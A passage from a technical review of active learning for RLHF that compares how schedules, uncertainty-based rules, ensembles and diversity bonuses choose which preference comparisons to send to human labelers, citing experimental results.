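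A constant schedule can unintentionally give early behavior more labels. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) points out that this happens when the team draws pairs from everything generated so far, because early behavior stays in the pool longer. Suppose each of four rounds adds the same number of new responses, and the team draws 5,000 pairs per round evenly from all the rounds so far. The first round's responses then get 5,000 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼), or about 10,400 labels, and the last round's get 1,250. Drawing each round's pairs from new responses avoids this.

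### Start a round when the policy has drifted

A calendar ignores how quickly the policy is changing. The team could instead let measurements start the next round:

1. During training, track the KL divergence from the last policy that people labeled, and how often the reward model prefers the current policy's responses to that policy's.
2. When either passes a limit, have people judge about 200 on-policy pairs.
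3. If the reward model's accuracy on them is well below its accuracy on held-out pairs from the last round, buy the next round. Otherwise, keep training.

Two hundred pairs are enough to detect drops as large as those at Meta, which ranged from about 11 to 17 percentage points. A drop can also occur because the responses in the new pairs are closer in quality, so the team should still check whether training on some of the new pairs helps.

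*CharacterFlywheel* comes closest to providing a tested limit on reward-model win rates. The reward model trained on user conversations preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while the one trained on internal conversations preferred it only 43.7% of the time. After release, one measure of user engagement fell by 2.9% and the other barely changed. The developers then decided to keep such win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%, and the next three versions did better. One failure and three successes are too few to establish where the limit should be. The developers also used the limit to decide when to stop optimizing, and they were collecting new labels for every version anyway.

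Setting a limit on KL divergence is harder. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a divergence of 200 nats was disastrous in the first round but tolerable in later ones, because by then the reward model had been trained on responses farther from the initial policy. A sensible limit would therefore increase as labels accumulate, and would depend on the model and the task.

Nobody appears to have compared drift-triggered rounds with rounds on a fixed schedule using the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues left adaptive schedules to future work. *RTPO* (2026) suggests using KL divergence to decide when to refresh the model that generates training data for an AI agent, but tests only never refreshing and refreshing at every stage. Refreshing at every stage raised accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks, from 23.3% to 29.1%. Refreshing that model takes computation,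 whereas a round of comparisons also needs people to be available.

Vendors who book their labelers weeks ahead can't respond to a trigger overnight. A team could reserve a weekly slot and use the measurements to decide how many pairs to send, if the contract allows it to carry unused labels forward.

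## Picking comparisons by one model's uncertainty

At the start of each round, the team chooses which 5,000 pairs to send to labelers from a candidate pool that may be much larger. The Bradley-Terry formula gives an exact expression for how much the reward model should learn from each label, and most uncertainty-based methods adapt this expression.

### How much one comparison can teach

Suppose a language model turns each prompt $x$ and response $y$ into a list of numerical features $\phi(x, y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta^\top \phi(x, y)$. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that training the reward model is then a logistic regression on the feature difference $z = \phi(x, y_1) - \phi(x, y_2)$. The predicted chance that a person prefers $y_1$ is $p = \sigma(\theta^\top z)$.

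Let $\ell$ be 1 if the person picks $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is $\ell \log p + (1-\ell)\log(1-p)$, and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $(\ell - p)\,z$. Before the label arrives, $\ell$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, so the expected outer product of this gradient with itself is

$$I(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - p)^2\big]\, z z^\top = p(1-p)\, z z^\top$$

This is the Fisher information of the comparison, which measures how sharply the label will separate good weights from bad ones. The first factor depends on how close the call is:

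| Predicted preference | $p(1-p)$ | Comparisons worth one 50–50 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 90–10 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 99–1 | 0.0099 | 25 |

When the model gives one response a 99% chance of being preferred, the human almost always picks that response, so the label adds very little information. A round of 5,000 such comparisons would provide as much information as about 200 comparisons near 50–50 with the same feature differences.

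The second factor grows with the square of the feature difference, so doubling the difference quadruples the information if $p$ stays the same. Two copies of one response are tied, but they have $z = 0$, so comparing them gives no information. The most informative pairs have large differences that cancel out in the reward model's score. For example, one health answer might be more thorough and the other easier to read, with equal scores. The label then helps show how people weigh thoroughness against readability.

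If the feature differences don't cancel, the two factors conflict. With a single feature, a larger difference adds information but also makes the prediction more lopsided, which reduces information. The information is greatest when the prediction is about 92–8, so choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50–50 doesn't maximize it.

### Turning information into a rule

Information from separate comparisons adds up. After $n$ of them, the total is

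$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The standard error of the predicted reward gap for a new pair is then approximately $s(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$.

D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of $H$, which makes the set of plausible weights as small as possible. G-optimal design, which the two-round sampler uses, minimizes the largest $s(z)$ in the pool. Finding the best 5,000 pairs jointly takes a lot of computation, so practical rules pick one pair at a time. For G-optimality, the usual rule picks the pair with the largest $s(z)$. For D-optimality, adding a pair multiplies the determinant by $1 + p(1-p)\,s(z)^2$, so the rule picks the pair with the largest $p(1-p)\,s(z)^2$.

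These shortcuts can pick different pairs. Suppose pair A has a 50–50 prediction and a standard error of 1, and pair B has a 99–1 prediction and a standard error of 2. The G-optimal shortcut picks B, but the D-optimal one picks A because A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.04.

The standard error $s(z)$ measures epistemic uncertainty, because it shrinks as the team labels similar pairs. But if people really are split evenly over a pair, the factor $p(1-p)$ stays at 0.25 however many labels the team collects.

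### Choosing the prompt as well as the pair

In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) choose the prompts as well as the response pairs, whereas many teams draw prompts at random. Their algorithm, APO, finds the pair with the largest $s(z)$ for each prompt, then picks the prompt whose pair has the largest value. After each label, it refits the reward model and updates $H$. The researchers prove an upper bound on the reward lost on the worst prompt. After $T$ labels, the bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so four times as many labels halve it.

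They also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, the two responses to every prompt but one differ only in the first of two features. On the exceptional prompt, the better response is worse on the first feature and better on the second. With a million prompts and 20,000 labels, there is at least a 96% chance that the team never samples the exceptional prompt and that every label favors the response that is higher on the first feature. The reward model then rewards only that feature and ranks the exceptional prompt's responses in the wrong order. APO would find this prompt quickly, because its responses differ along a direction in feature space that no label has covered.

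But the proof measures a policy by its performance on its worst prompt. A policy that fails on only one prompt in a million does very well on average, so the result doesn't show that choosing prompts at random wastes much of an ordinary comparison budget.

Das and colleagues tested a simplified version of APO that labels pairs in batches and, to save computation, drops the $p(1-p)$ weights from $H$. With fixed features, the labels then don't affect which pairs it picks, so a team could work out the whole order before buying any labels. This would help if the labeling vendor has a long turnaround, but it makes the method closer to coverage-based selection.

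In the first experiment, GPT-2 learned to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the labeler. A reward model trained on the 5% of 5,000 pairs that APO picked was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. The second experiment used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and chat prompts, with a larger reward model as the labeler. With 2,000 labels each, the APO policy beat the random-selection policy on 60% of test prompts. However, Das and colleagues had built the pool for this experiment to make careful selection matter. In 56% of its pairs, the labeler scored the two responses within 1 point of each other, compared with about 43% in the source data.

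### Asking only when the model is unsure

A company that collects comparisons from its users can't rank a whole pool in advance, because pairs arrive one at a time. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2025) therefore requests a label only if $s(z)$, computed without the $p(1-p)$ weights, exceeds a fixed threshold $\Gamma$.

The number of requests stays bounded no matter how many pairs arrive. The proof, which Ji and colleagues set out in the paper's first version, counts the squared standard errors of the $n$ labeled pairs. Each is at least $\Gamma^2$. But each label also reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs, which limits the total:

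$$n\,\Gamma^2 \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\{1, s(z_i)^2\} \;\le\; 2d \log\!\left(1 + \frac{nL^2}{\lambda d}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $L$ limits the size of a feature difference. The number of labels is therefore at most about $d/\Gamma^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. To guarantee that the skipped pairs cause no further regret, $\Gamma$ must be about $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest reward gap between a best response and a worse one. Substituting this value gives the query bound, $d^2/\Delta^2$.

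The bound is far too large to plan a budget with. Ji and colleagues mention a smallest gap of 0.5 on a 10-point scale in one dataset, which is 0.05 when rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 features, so $d^2/\Delta^2 \approx 6.7$ billion. With that gap, a budget of 20,000 comparisons would cover about seven features.

Their practical method, ADPO, applies the idea to DPO but replaces the standard error with the predicted reward gap. If the gap is at most $\gamma$, the method requests a human label. Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. This changes what the rule measures, since a pair can have a small gap because people are evenly split or because the model wasn't trained on anything like it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the query bound doesn't cover ADPO.

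The ADPO experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and 62,000 existing comparisons, with each label hidden until ADPO requested it. The table shows the average over three multiple-choice benchmarks, the score out of 10 on the chat test MT-Bench, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Labels used | Multiple choice | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62,000 | 62.8 | 7.41 | 13.6% |
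| ADPO | 16,000 | 65.9 | 7.20 | 12.7% |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 34,000 | 62.9 | not reported | not reported |

ADPO used about a quarter as many labels as DPO and did slightly worse on both chat tests. About three quarters of its multiple-choice gain came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and the gain nearly disappeared without pseudo-labels. Even matching DPO with 34,000 labels is little evidence that the selection rule helps, because ordinary DPO had almost stopped improving by 30,000.

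The model was also overconfident in its pseudo-labels. With $\gamma = 1.3$, it gave each one at least a 79% chance of being right, but only 76% matched the dataset's labels.

### Leaving settled pairs alone

A wide margin of error doesn't matter if the winner is already clear. Suppose the predicted gap is 3 points, give or take 2, for one pair and 0.1 points, give or take 0.5, for another. APO would select the first pair, even though its winner is not in doubt. The method in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) would select the second.

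Their greedy rule scores each pair by the half-width of its confidence interval minus the size of the predicted gap. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A negative score means the whole interval is on one side of zero, so the rule picks other pairs to label.

They also give a slower algorithm with a guarantee. Ideally, labels would follow the distribution that minimizes

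$$\max_{z} \; \frac{z^\top H^{-1} z}{(z^\top \theta^*)^2}$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the true weights. Dividing by the squared true gap gives near-ties priority. Since $\theta^*$ is unknown, the algorithm works in stages:

1. Collect a first set of labels using G-optimal design and estimate the weights.
2. Compute a design that measures the undecided pairs to a set precision, then collect those labels.
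3. Drop the pairs whose estimated gap exceeds the precision, halve the precision and repeat step 2 until no pairs are left.
4. Collect fresh labels on all the pairs chosen in step 2, and fit the final reward model to these alone.

The last step roughly doubles the resources needed for the main stages. It is included because the confidence intervals are valid only if earlier answers didn't influence which pairs are in the final data.

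With high probability, the reward model ranks every pair in the pool correctly. The number of labels depends mainly on the minimum value of the expression above, which is small when the pool has few near-ties that are hard to measure. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels any method needs. If no true gap exceeds 3 points, the minimum value of the expression is at most 2.8 times the main term of that lower bound, but the full guarantee includes logarithms and other terms.

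For example, suppose $d$ pairs each test a different feature, and the true gap is 1 point for all but one pair, where it is $\varepsilon$. Picking the largest standard error spreads the labels almost evenly and takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ of them, while the greedy rule takes about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the greedy rule needs 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

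However, half of those 200 labels are used to rank two responses that are only 0.1 points apart, so a policy that prefers the worse one loses only that much. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank all responses, not just find the best, but they don't establish how ranking accuracy affects the trained policy.

They tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using existing human labels. The reward model was a linear layer on fixed features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and each method chose 50 pairs at a time. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule produced more accurate reward models than random selection, APO, D-optimal design and two other rules. D-optimal design started well but then improved slowly. Picking the pairs predicted to be closest started slowly but caught up. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight responses,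 the greedy rule again did best on average, though some differences were within the margin of error.

Picking only the closest pairs worked poorly in a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 near-ties, where the near-ties all varied along nearly the same direction. Even after 20,000 labels, this rule had settled far fewer pairs than any other method, because it kept selecting near-ties, whose labels gave little information about the other directions.

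### Using the policy's own gradients

Fixed features from a separate model may miss what the policy itself needs to learn. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, take the features from the policy. The gradient of the reward that DPO implies for a response shows how each of the policy's parameters would change that reward. The rule picks the pair that maximizes

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad g = \nabla r_\theta(x, y_1) - \nabla r_\theta(x, y_2)$$

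where $V$ sums $g g^\top$ over the pairs already chosen. A pair scores highly if training on it would move the parameters in a direction that earlier labels have not covered.

In each iteration, the current policy writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which makes 3,000 pairs. The method computes the gradients for a small set of added parameters, compresses each one to 8,192 numbers and rescales it to a fixed norm, since response length would otherwise affect the scores. It then picks 50 pairs, updating $V$ after each so that the batch doesn't fill with near-duplicates. The experimental version of APO doesn't have this safeguard.

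Lin and colleagues tested three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on summaries and long answers, using a reward model both to label comparisons and to judge the results. ActiveDPO generally produced the highest rewards, although on summaries with Llama-2 the other methods reached similar rewards by the last iteration. The comparison with APO is uneven because APO kept choosing from old responses while ActiveDPO chose from new ones.

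Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 50 would take 400 iterations and require computing 1.2 million response gradients. Using four batches of 5,000 would make the computation manageable, but most choices would rely on gradients computed before the round's training.

### Why one method looks for large predicted gaps

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, propose a two-step rule whose second step is the opposite of picking near-ties. For summaries, it works as follows:

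1. Draw 8,192 prompts and keep the 2,048 with the highest predictive entropy, which is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over eight sampled responses. High entropy means that the policy spreads its probability over many different responses.
2. Generate a pair of responses for each remaining prompt and label the 128 pairs with the largest predicted reward gap.

The second step is meant to find confident mistakes. DPO weights each comparison by the probability the policy gave to the losing response being preferred. If the policy gives one response a 95% chance of being preferred, the weight is 0.05 if the person picks that response and 0.95 if they pick the other. A near-tie has a weight of about 0.5 whichever response the person picks.

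This works only if the confident predictions are often wrong. For predictions made with 95% confidence, the average weight is 0.095 if they are right 95% of the time and 0.32 if they are right 70% of the time. It exceeds 0.5 only if they are wrong more often than right. But large weights don't guarantee progress. If people are split 50–50 and the model already predicts this, the updates cancel out on average. If people prefer the first response 70% of the time and the model predicts 95%, the updates move the prediction toward 70% on average.

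Muldrew and colleagues ran nine repetitions with GPT-4 as both labeler and judge. The figures are win rates against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for summarization.

| Task and labels | Random | Large gap only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Movie reviews, 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

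The standard errors are about 0.5 to 1 point. Entropy added little, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the gap alone. They also confirmed that the rule found many confident mistakes.

As the model improves, its large predicted gaps are more often correct, and the rule starts to select comparisons whose labels confirm what the model already predicts. Lin and colleagues saw this pattern with Llama-2: the rule did well in the first iteration but later fell behind random selection. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, the rule averaged 62.9 on the multiple-choice tests with 30,000 labels, matching DPO with all 62,000 labels.

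### Can people answer the close calls?

The main objection to asking about near-ties is that people answer them least consistently, as the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested. The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for some of this inconsistency. Under the model, two independent answers to a true tie agree only half the time, and the value of 0.25 reflects this. Inconsistency on close pairs is a problem only if it exceeds what the model predicts.

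To see how much guessing would matter, suppose people toss a coin on a fraction $g$ of comparisons and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model. The chance of picking the first response becomes $q = (1-g)\,p + g/2$, and the information becomes

$$\frac{\big[(1-g)\,p(1-p)\big]^2}{q(1-q)}\; z z^\top$$

| Predicted preference | No guessing | 20% guessing on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
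| 90–10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| 99–1 | 0.0099 | 0.0007 |

If labelers guess at the same rate on every pair, the guesses do the most harm on easy pairs, because one wrong guess on a 99–1 pair is strong but false evidence. Near-ties lose their advantage only if labelers guess mainly on those pairs. For example, a 50–50 pair on which labelers guess 40% of the time carries as much information as a 90–10 pair on which they never guess.

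Systematic shortcuts by labelers would do more damage. If labelers pick the longer answer when they can't tell which is better, a reward model trained on many near-ties will learn that people prefer longer answers, and collecting more of these labels will reinforce this error.

Near-ties may also be of little use even when people judge them carefully. Ji and colleagues treat responses that people can hardly tell apart as equally good. If so, there is no reason to pay people to compare them. Pairing two strong responses gave poor results in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which is consistent with this, although those pairing rules weren't designed specifically to find ties.

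Zhao and Jun's test on Anthropic's data is the best answer to this objection, because its labels came from people and included whatever mistakes they made on close pairs. The greedy rule still performed better. But it balances closeness against uncertainty, so the result doesn't support picking near-ties alone. Muldrew and colleagues' experiment doesn't help here, because its labels came from GPT-4, which gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when asked twice about each of 50 pairs.

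### What policy drift does to the uncertainty

All of these scores come from a model trained on earlier responses, and that model can be most confident where it is most wrong. For example, the reward model that multiplies word count by a constant always favors longer answers, but people like health answers best at about 200 words. Suppose the constant was set at 0.02 points per word by 5,000 comparisons of short answers, each with a 50-word gap, and the policy now writes answers of 300 and 500 words. The reward model scores the longer answer 4 points higher, with a standard error of only 0.13, and so predicts a 98% preference for it, although people prefer the shorter one.

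The standard error is small because it is calculated as if the relation learned on short answers also held for long ones. Zhao and Jun's rule would treat this pair as settled. ADPO would do worse, since it would train on its own wrong prediction. Muldrew's rule would send the pair to a labeler because the gap is large. APO would too, if the pool also contained short answers, because the feature difference is large. This is an argument for requesting some labels on confident predictions just after the policy has changed, when they are most likely to be wrong.

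Fixed features can also miss new behavior. If the reference policy never used headings, the features may barely reflect them, and two answers that differ only in their headings have $z$ close to zero. The standard error is then also close to zero, so APO doesn't select the pair. A closest-pair rule would select it, but a reward model with no feature for headings couldn't learn from the label.

ActiveDPO partly avoids this by recomputing the gradients for old and new pairs with the current policy. Lin and colleagues show that a selection made for one model may not suit another. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-2B on each half of a dataset, then trained both copies on each of three sets of comparisons. The set that gave one copy its best win rate gave the other its worst. Policy drift is usually smaller than the difference between these two copies, but it raises the same concern about pairs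 chosen before training.

A team can limit the problem by choosing only among on-policy responses, while keeping the old comparisons in $H$ so that it doesn't request the same information twice. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines an on-policy criterion with a measure of epistemic uncertainty and a clustering step that removes similar queries. On simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, *DUO* outperformed earlier methods with the same number of queries. An on-policy pool makes the team more likely to ask about the 300- and 500-word answers, but a score that relies on the reward model's confidence can still rank them last.

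## Picking comparisons on which several reward models disagree

An ensemble of reward models helps separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, which a single model's 50–50 prediction can't do. Each member starts from different random weights and often trains on a different resampling of the same comparisons. Where the labels are enough to determine the prediction, the members end up agreeing. Elsewhere, their predictions still depend on their starting weights, so they disagree.

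### Measuring disagreement

Suppose five reward models each predict the chance that a person prefers the first of two responses:

| Five predictions | Average | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.02 bits |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.128 | 0.42 bits |

The average prediction is 0.5 in every row, so a rule that picks the pair with the average closest to 0.5 would rank these pairs equally. But a label on the top pair provides very little information, since all five models already predict about 0.5. A label on the bottom pair will be strong evidence against two of the models, whichever response the human prefers.

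Mutual information measures how much a label should reveal about which reward model is right. For $K$ models with predictions $p_k$ and average prediction $\bar p$, it is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H(\bar p)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. The average of the $H(p_k)$ is the uncertainty that would remain even if the team knew which model was right, because people's answers vary. In the bottom row, the total is 1 bit and the average is 0.58 bits, so the models' disagreement accounts for the other 0.42 bits.

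When the models' predicted reward gaps differ only slightly, with standard deviation $s$, the mutual information is about $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)s^2$ nats. This is half the score that D-optimal design gives a pair, so an ensemble estimates that score without assuming that rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features.

Variance is about $[p(1-p)]^2 s^2$, so it favors lopsided pairs less than mutual information does. If half the models predict 0.4 and half predict 0.6, the variance is 0.01 and the mutual information is 0.03 bits. If they predict 0.79 and 0.99, the variance is the same but the mutual information is 0.09 bits. This fits Kaufmann and colleagues' observation that selecting by information gain tends to produce questions people find easier to answer.

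### Early results with robots and video games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on comparisons drawn with replacement from the full set. They generated ten times as many pairs of video clips as they needed and asked about those for which the models' predictions had the highest variance.

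They then removed parts of the method one at a time, using a simulated labeler that gave 700 labels per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. Selecting by disagreement did worse than random selection on some tasks, though by a later count it helped on about three quarters of the tasks. Collecting every label at the start of training did poorly because the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on forever. The evidence was therefore stronger for collecting labels throughout training than for choosing them by disagreement.

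A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) went back to selecting comparisons at random in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They found that selecting by ensemble disagreement did no better and slowed down the reward model's updates.

Results on simulated robots were mixed too. *PEBBLE* (2021) found that disagreement beat random selection on a four-legged walking task but added nothing on two simpler ones. Lee and colleagues also saw a gain on the four-legged robot. When they let the simulated labeler declare ties, selecting uncertain pairs produced more ties than random selection but still led to better policies. Both papers found similar benefits from picking pairs by the entropy of the predicted choice, which needs only one reward model, so they are weak evidence for training an ensemble. Query-policy misalignment may also have made disagreement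 less effective, since pairs were selected from old behavior as well as new.

### Ten small heads on a fixed language model

Training several language models as separate reward models takes a lot of computation. An epistemic neural network is an alternative that needs less. It takes an extra input, the epistemic index, and each value of the index gives a different plausible reward function. In the simplest version, the index selects one of several small networks, called heads, that all read the internal representation of a response from the same large model, called the backbone.

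In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) put ten reward-predicting heads on Gemini Nano, a small Google model. The policy stayed fixed. For each prompt, it generated 100 responses, and a selection rule picked two. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro then chose between the two with Bradley-Terry probabilities. To test the heads, Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano generate 100 responses to each new prompt and kept the one with the highest predicted reward.

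They compared four ways to pick the pair:

- Passive sampling takes two of the model's responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favors responses that a single reward model scores highly.
- Infomax takes the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across the heads.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two heads at random and takes each one's favorite response.

Double Thompson sampling did best over five runs. It needed about a tenth of the labels to match what passive sampling achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it selects comparisons for their information, whether or not that helps to find good responses. For instance, the heads may disagree strongly about which of two rude answers is worse, even though the policy should give neither.

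Liu and colleagues combine the two ideas for teams that use paid labelers. Their rule picks the response that a randomly drawn reward model scores highest, then pairs it with the response whose comparison against it is most uncertain. Every labeled comparison therefore includes at least one response that might be the best.

Disagreement among heads could be noise, so Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested the ensemble's uncertainty directly, by having it predict several labels jointly. In the table of five predictions, the top row implies that two people judging the pair will agree 50% of the time. The bottom row implies 76%, because both people will probably pick the first response if the models at 0.9 are right, and the second if the models at 0.1 are right. After 40,000 labels, the ensemble predicted single labels about as well as one reward model did, but it was much better at joint predictions.

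### The tenfold saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*

Asghari and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested choosing comparisons by disagreement while the policy changed throughout training. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 prompts on subjects from coding to summarization. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback supplied all the labels in place of people, and also judged the results.

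Training repeats these steps:

1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, 100 heads predict the choice probability for all 120 possible pairs, and the pair with the greatest variance goes to the labeler.
3. The 64 labels update the main reward model and then each head.
4. The updated reward model's predictions train the policy, which writes the next batch of responses.

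Each head combines two small networks, one fixed at its random starting weights and one trained on the labels. The trained network learns to offset the random one on familiar kinds of response, so the heads agree on those but disagree on unfamiliar kinds, where nothing has offset the random network. The extra networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

One prompt asked whether a remark about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. The heads disagreed most when comparing "positive" with "Neutral" and least when comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." The heads had not yet been trained on any labels, so their disagreement reflected only how differently the backbone represented the responses. At the start of training, selecting by disagreement therefore works much like coverage-based selection.

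Asghari and colleagues compared four versions of RLHF:

| Version | When the responses are refreshed | How the pair is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Never, all come from the starting policy | Two at random |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels | Two at random |
| Online | After every 64 labels | Two at random out of sixteen |
| Information-directed | After every 64 labels | Greatest variance out of sixteen |

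The information-directed version did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels it matched the offline version with 200,000.

The tenfold saving comes from all the changes combined, and disagreement accounts for only part of it. Comparing the online and information-directed versions isolates the effect of selection, because they are otherwise nearly the same. The information-directed version has a larger main head, but a larger head didn't help the other versions. Asghari and colleagues don't report how many labels selection saves on its own.

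Fresher responses explain only part of the gap between the offline and online versions. The online version also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its sixteen responses, whereas the offline version uses random pairs. In addition, the online version adds a small positive constant to each training signal, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, because online training eventually collapsed without it.

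Results from the periodic version are of little use to a team that buys 5,000 comparisons in each of four rounds. The first refresh comes after 25,600 labels, but this example budget runs out at 20,000. Up to that point, periodic and offline training collect the same data.

The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each version's win rate with the curve

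$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted. They project that the information-directed version with a million labels would match the offline version with a billion, which is 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the tenfold comparison. Going from a 10-fold to a 1,000-fold saving requires $b$ to be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed version. If it were 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

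Maximizing variance worked here, although infomax had fallen behind in the 2024 experiment, plausibly because the policy was now improving. A fixed model keeps producing poor responses for infomax to select, but an improving policy produces fewer of them. A pool of sixteen also contains fewer extreme cases than a pool of 100. Asghari and colleagues don't report a comparison with double Thompson sampling, so their result doesn't show that infomax is the better rule.

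### When all the reward models make the same mistake

An ensemble reveals an error only if its members make different errors. Five copies of the reward model that only counts words, trained on resamplings of the same short health answers, would all wrongly favor the 500-word answer over the 300-word one with about the same confidence. The variance of their predictions would be around 0.000005, so a rule that selects pairs by disagreement would almost never pick this one.

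Heads on a shared backbone also miss whatever its fixed features don't capture. If the backbone barely represents headings, the heads will agree closely about them, and increasing the number of heads from two to a hundred won't change that.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that choosing comparisons with an ensemble can fail to beat random selection even when the backbones are trained too. They fine-tuned whole reward models from one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, giving each a different random final layer and a different half of the data. At each step, a selection rule picked one of 16 random pairs of Reddit summaries that people had already labeled. After 4,096 labels, neither ensemble variance nor Thompson sampling had produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection.

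To find out why, they generated labels from a reward model whose exact probabilities they knew. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. Even at 0.36, if both quantities were roughly normal, the one of two pairs with more disagreement would have the larger error only about 62% of the time. Gleave and Irving suspect that models fine-tuned from the same starting point are too similar, and they suggest pretraining several smaller models separately. Their test may understate the benefit of selection because they could only choose among existing pairs.

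Later methods are designed to preserve diversity with less computation. Dwaracherla and colleagues penalize each head for moving away from its own random starting weights, and the fixed random networks in the 2026 method have a similar purpose. Both make the heads differ on inputs unlike the training data, but neither can restore a distinction that the backbone has lost.

### Avoiding the same prompt ten times

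A team that selects a large batch by disagreement may also buy hundreds of labels that provide nearly the same information, because if the ensemble is uncertain about one kind of prompt, all the pairs of that kind score highly. Updating the ensemble after each label would prevent this, but a team that orders 5,000 comparisons at once can't do that.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, address this by also rewarding unfamiliar prompts. Their method, BAL-PM, picks the pair with the highest value of

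$$I(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\left[\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right]$$

The first term is the mutual information. $D(x)$ is proportional to the distance from the prompt to its 13th-nearest neighbor in the language model's representation, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ counts the prompts in that neighborhood that the rule has already selected. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm. Melo and colleagues set $d = 1$, so the first selected neighbor lowers the bracket by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3. The rule updates $n(x)$ after every pick, while the mutual information stays the same until the labels for the whole batch arrive.

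The BAL-PM experiments used the same Reddit summaries, with real human labels, a frozen 7-billion-parameter backbone and batches of 320 pairs. Picking by mutual information alone did no better than random selection, and only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. In one batch, the same prompt appeared more than ten times. BAL-PM reached the same predictive accuracy as random selection with 33% fewer labels when tested on Reddit posts and 68% fewer when tested on news summaries. With a 33% reduction, about 13,400 labels would give the same accuracy as 20,000 randomly selected ones.

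Results got worse when Melo and colleagues removed either term, and much worse when they replaced the mutual information with total uncertainty, $H(\bar p)$. This is some of the best evidence for distinguishing disagreement from total uncertainty, because the labels came from people.

But the dataset probably made diversity look unusually valuable. It had about 14,000 distinct prompts for more than 92,000 pairs, or six to seven pairs per prompt on average. A team that collects one pair per prompt can't pick the same prompt twice, although it can still pick many similar prompts. Melo and colleagues also measured only the reward model's predictions and trained no policy. They acknowledge that a bonus for unusual prompts can favor nonsensical ones if these are spread thinly across the backbone's representation.

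### Letting the ensemble label what it agrees on

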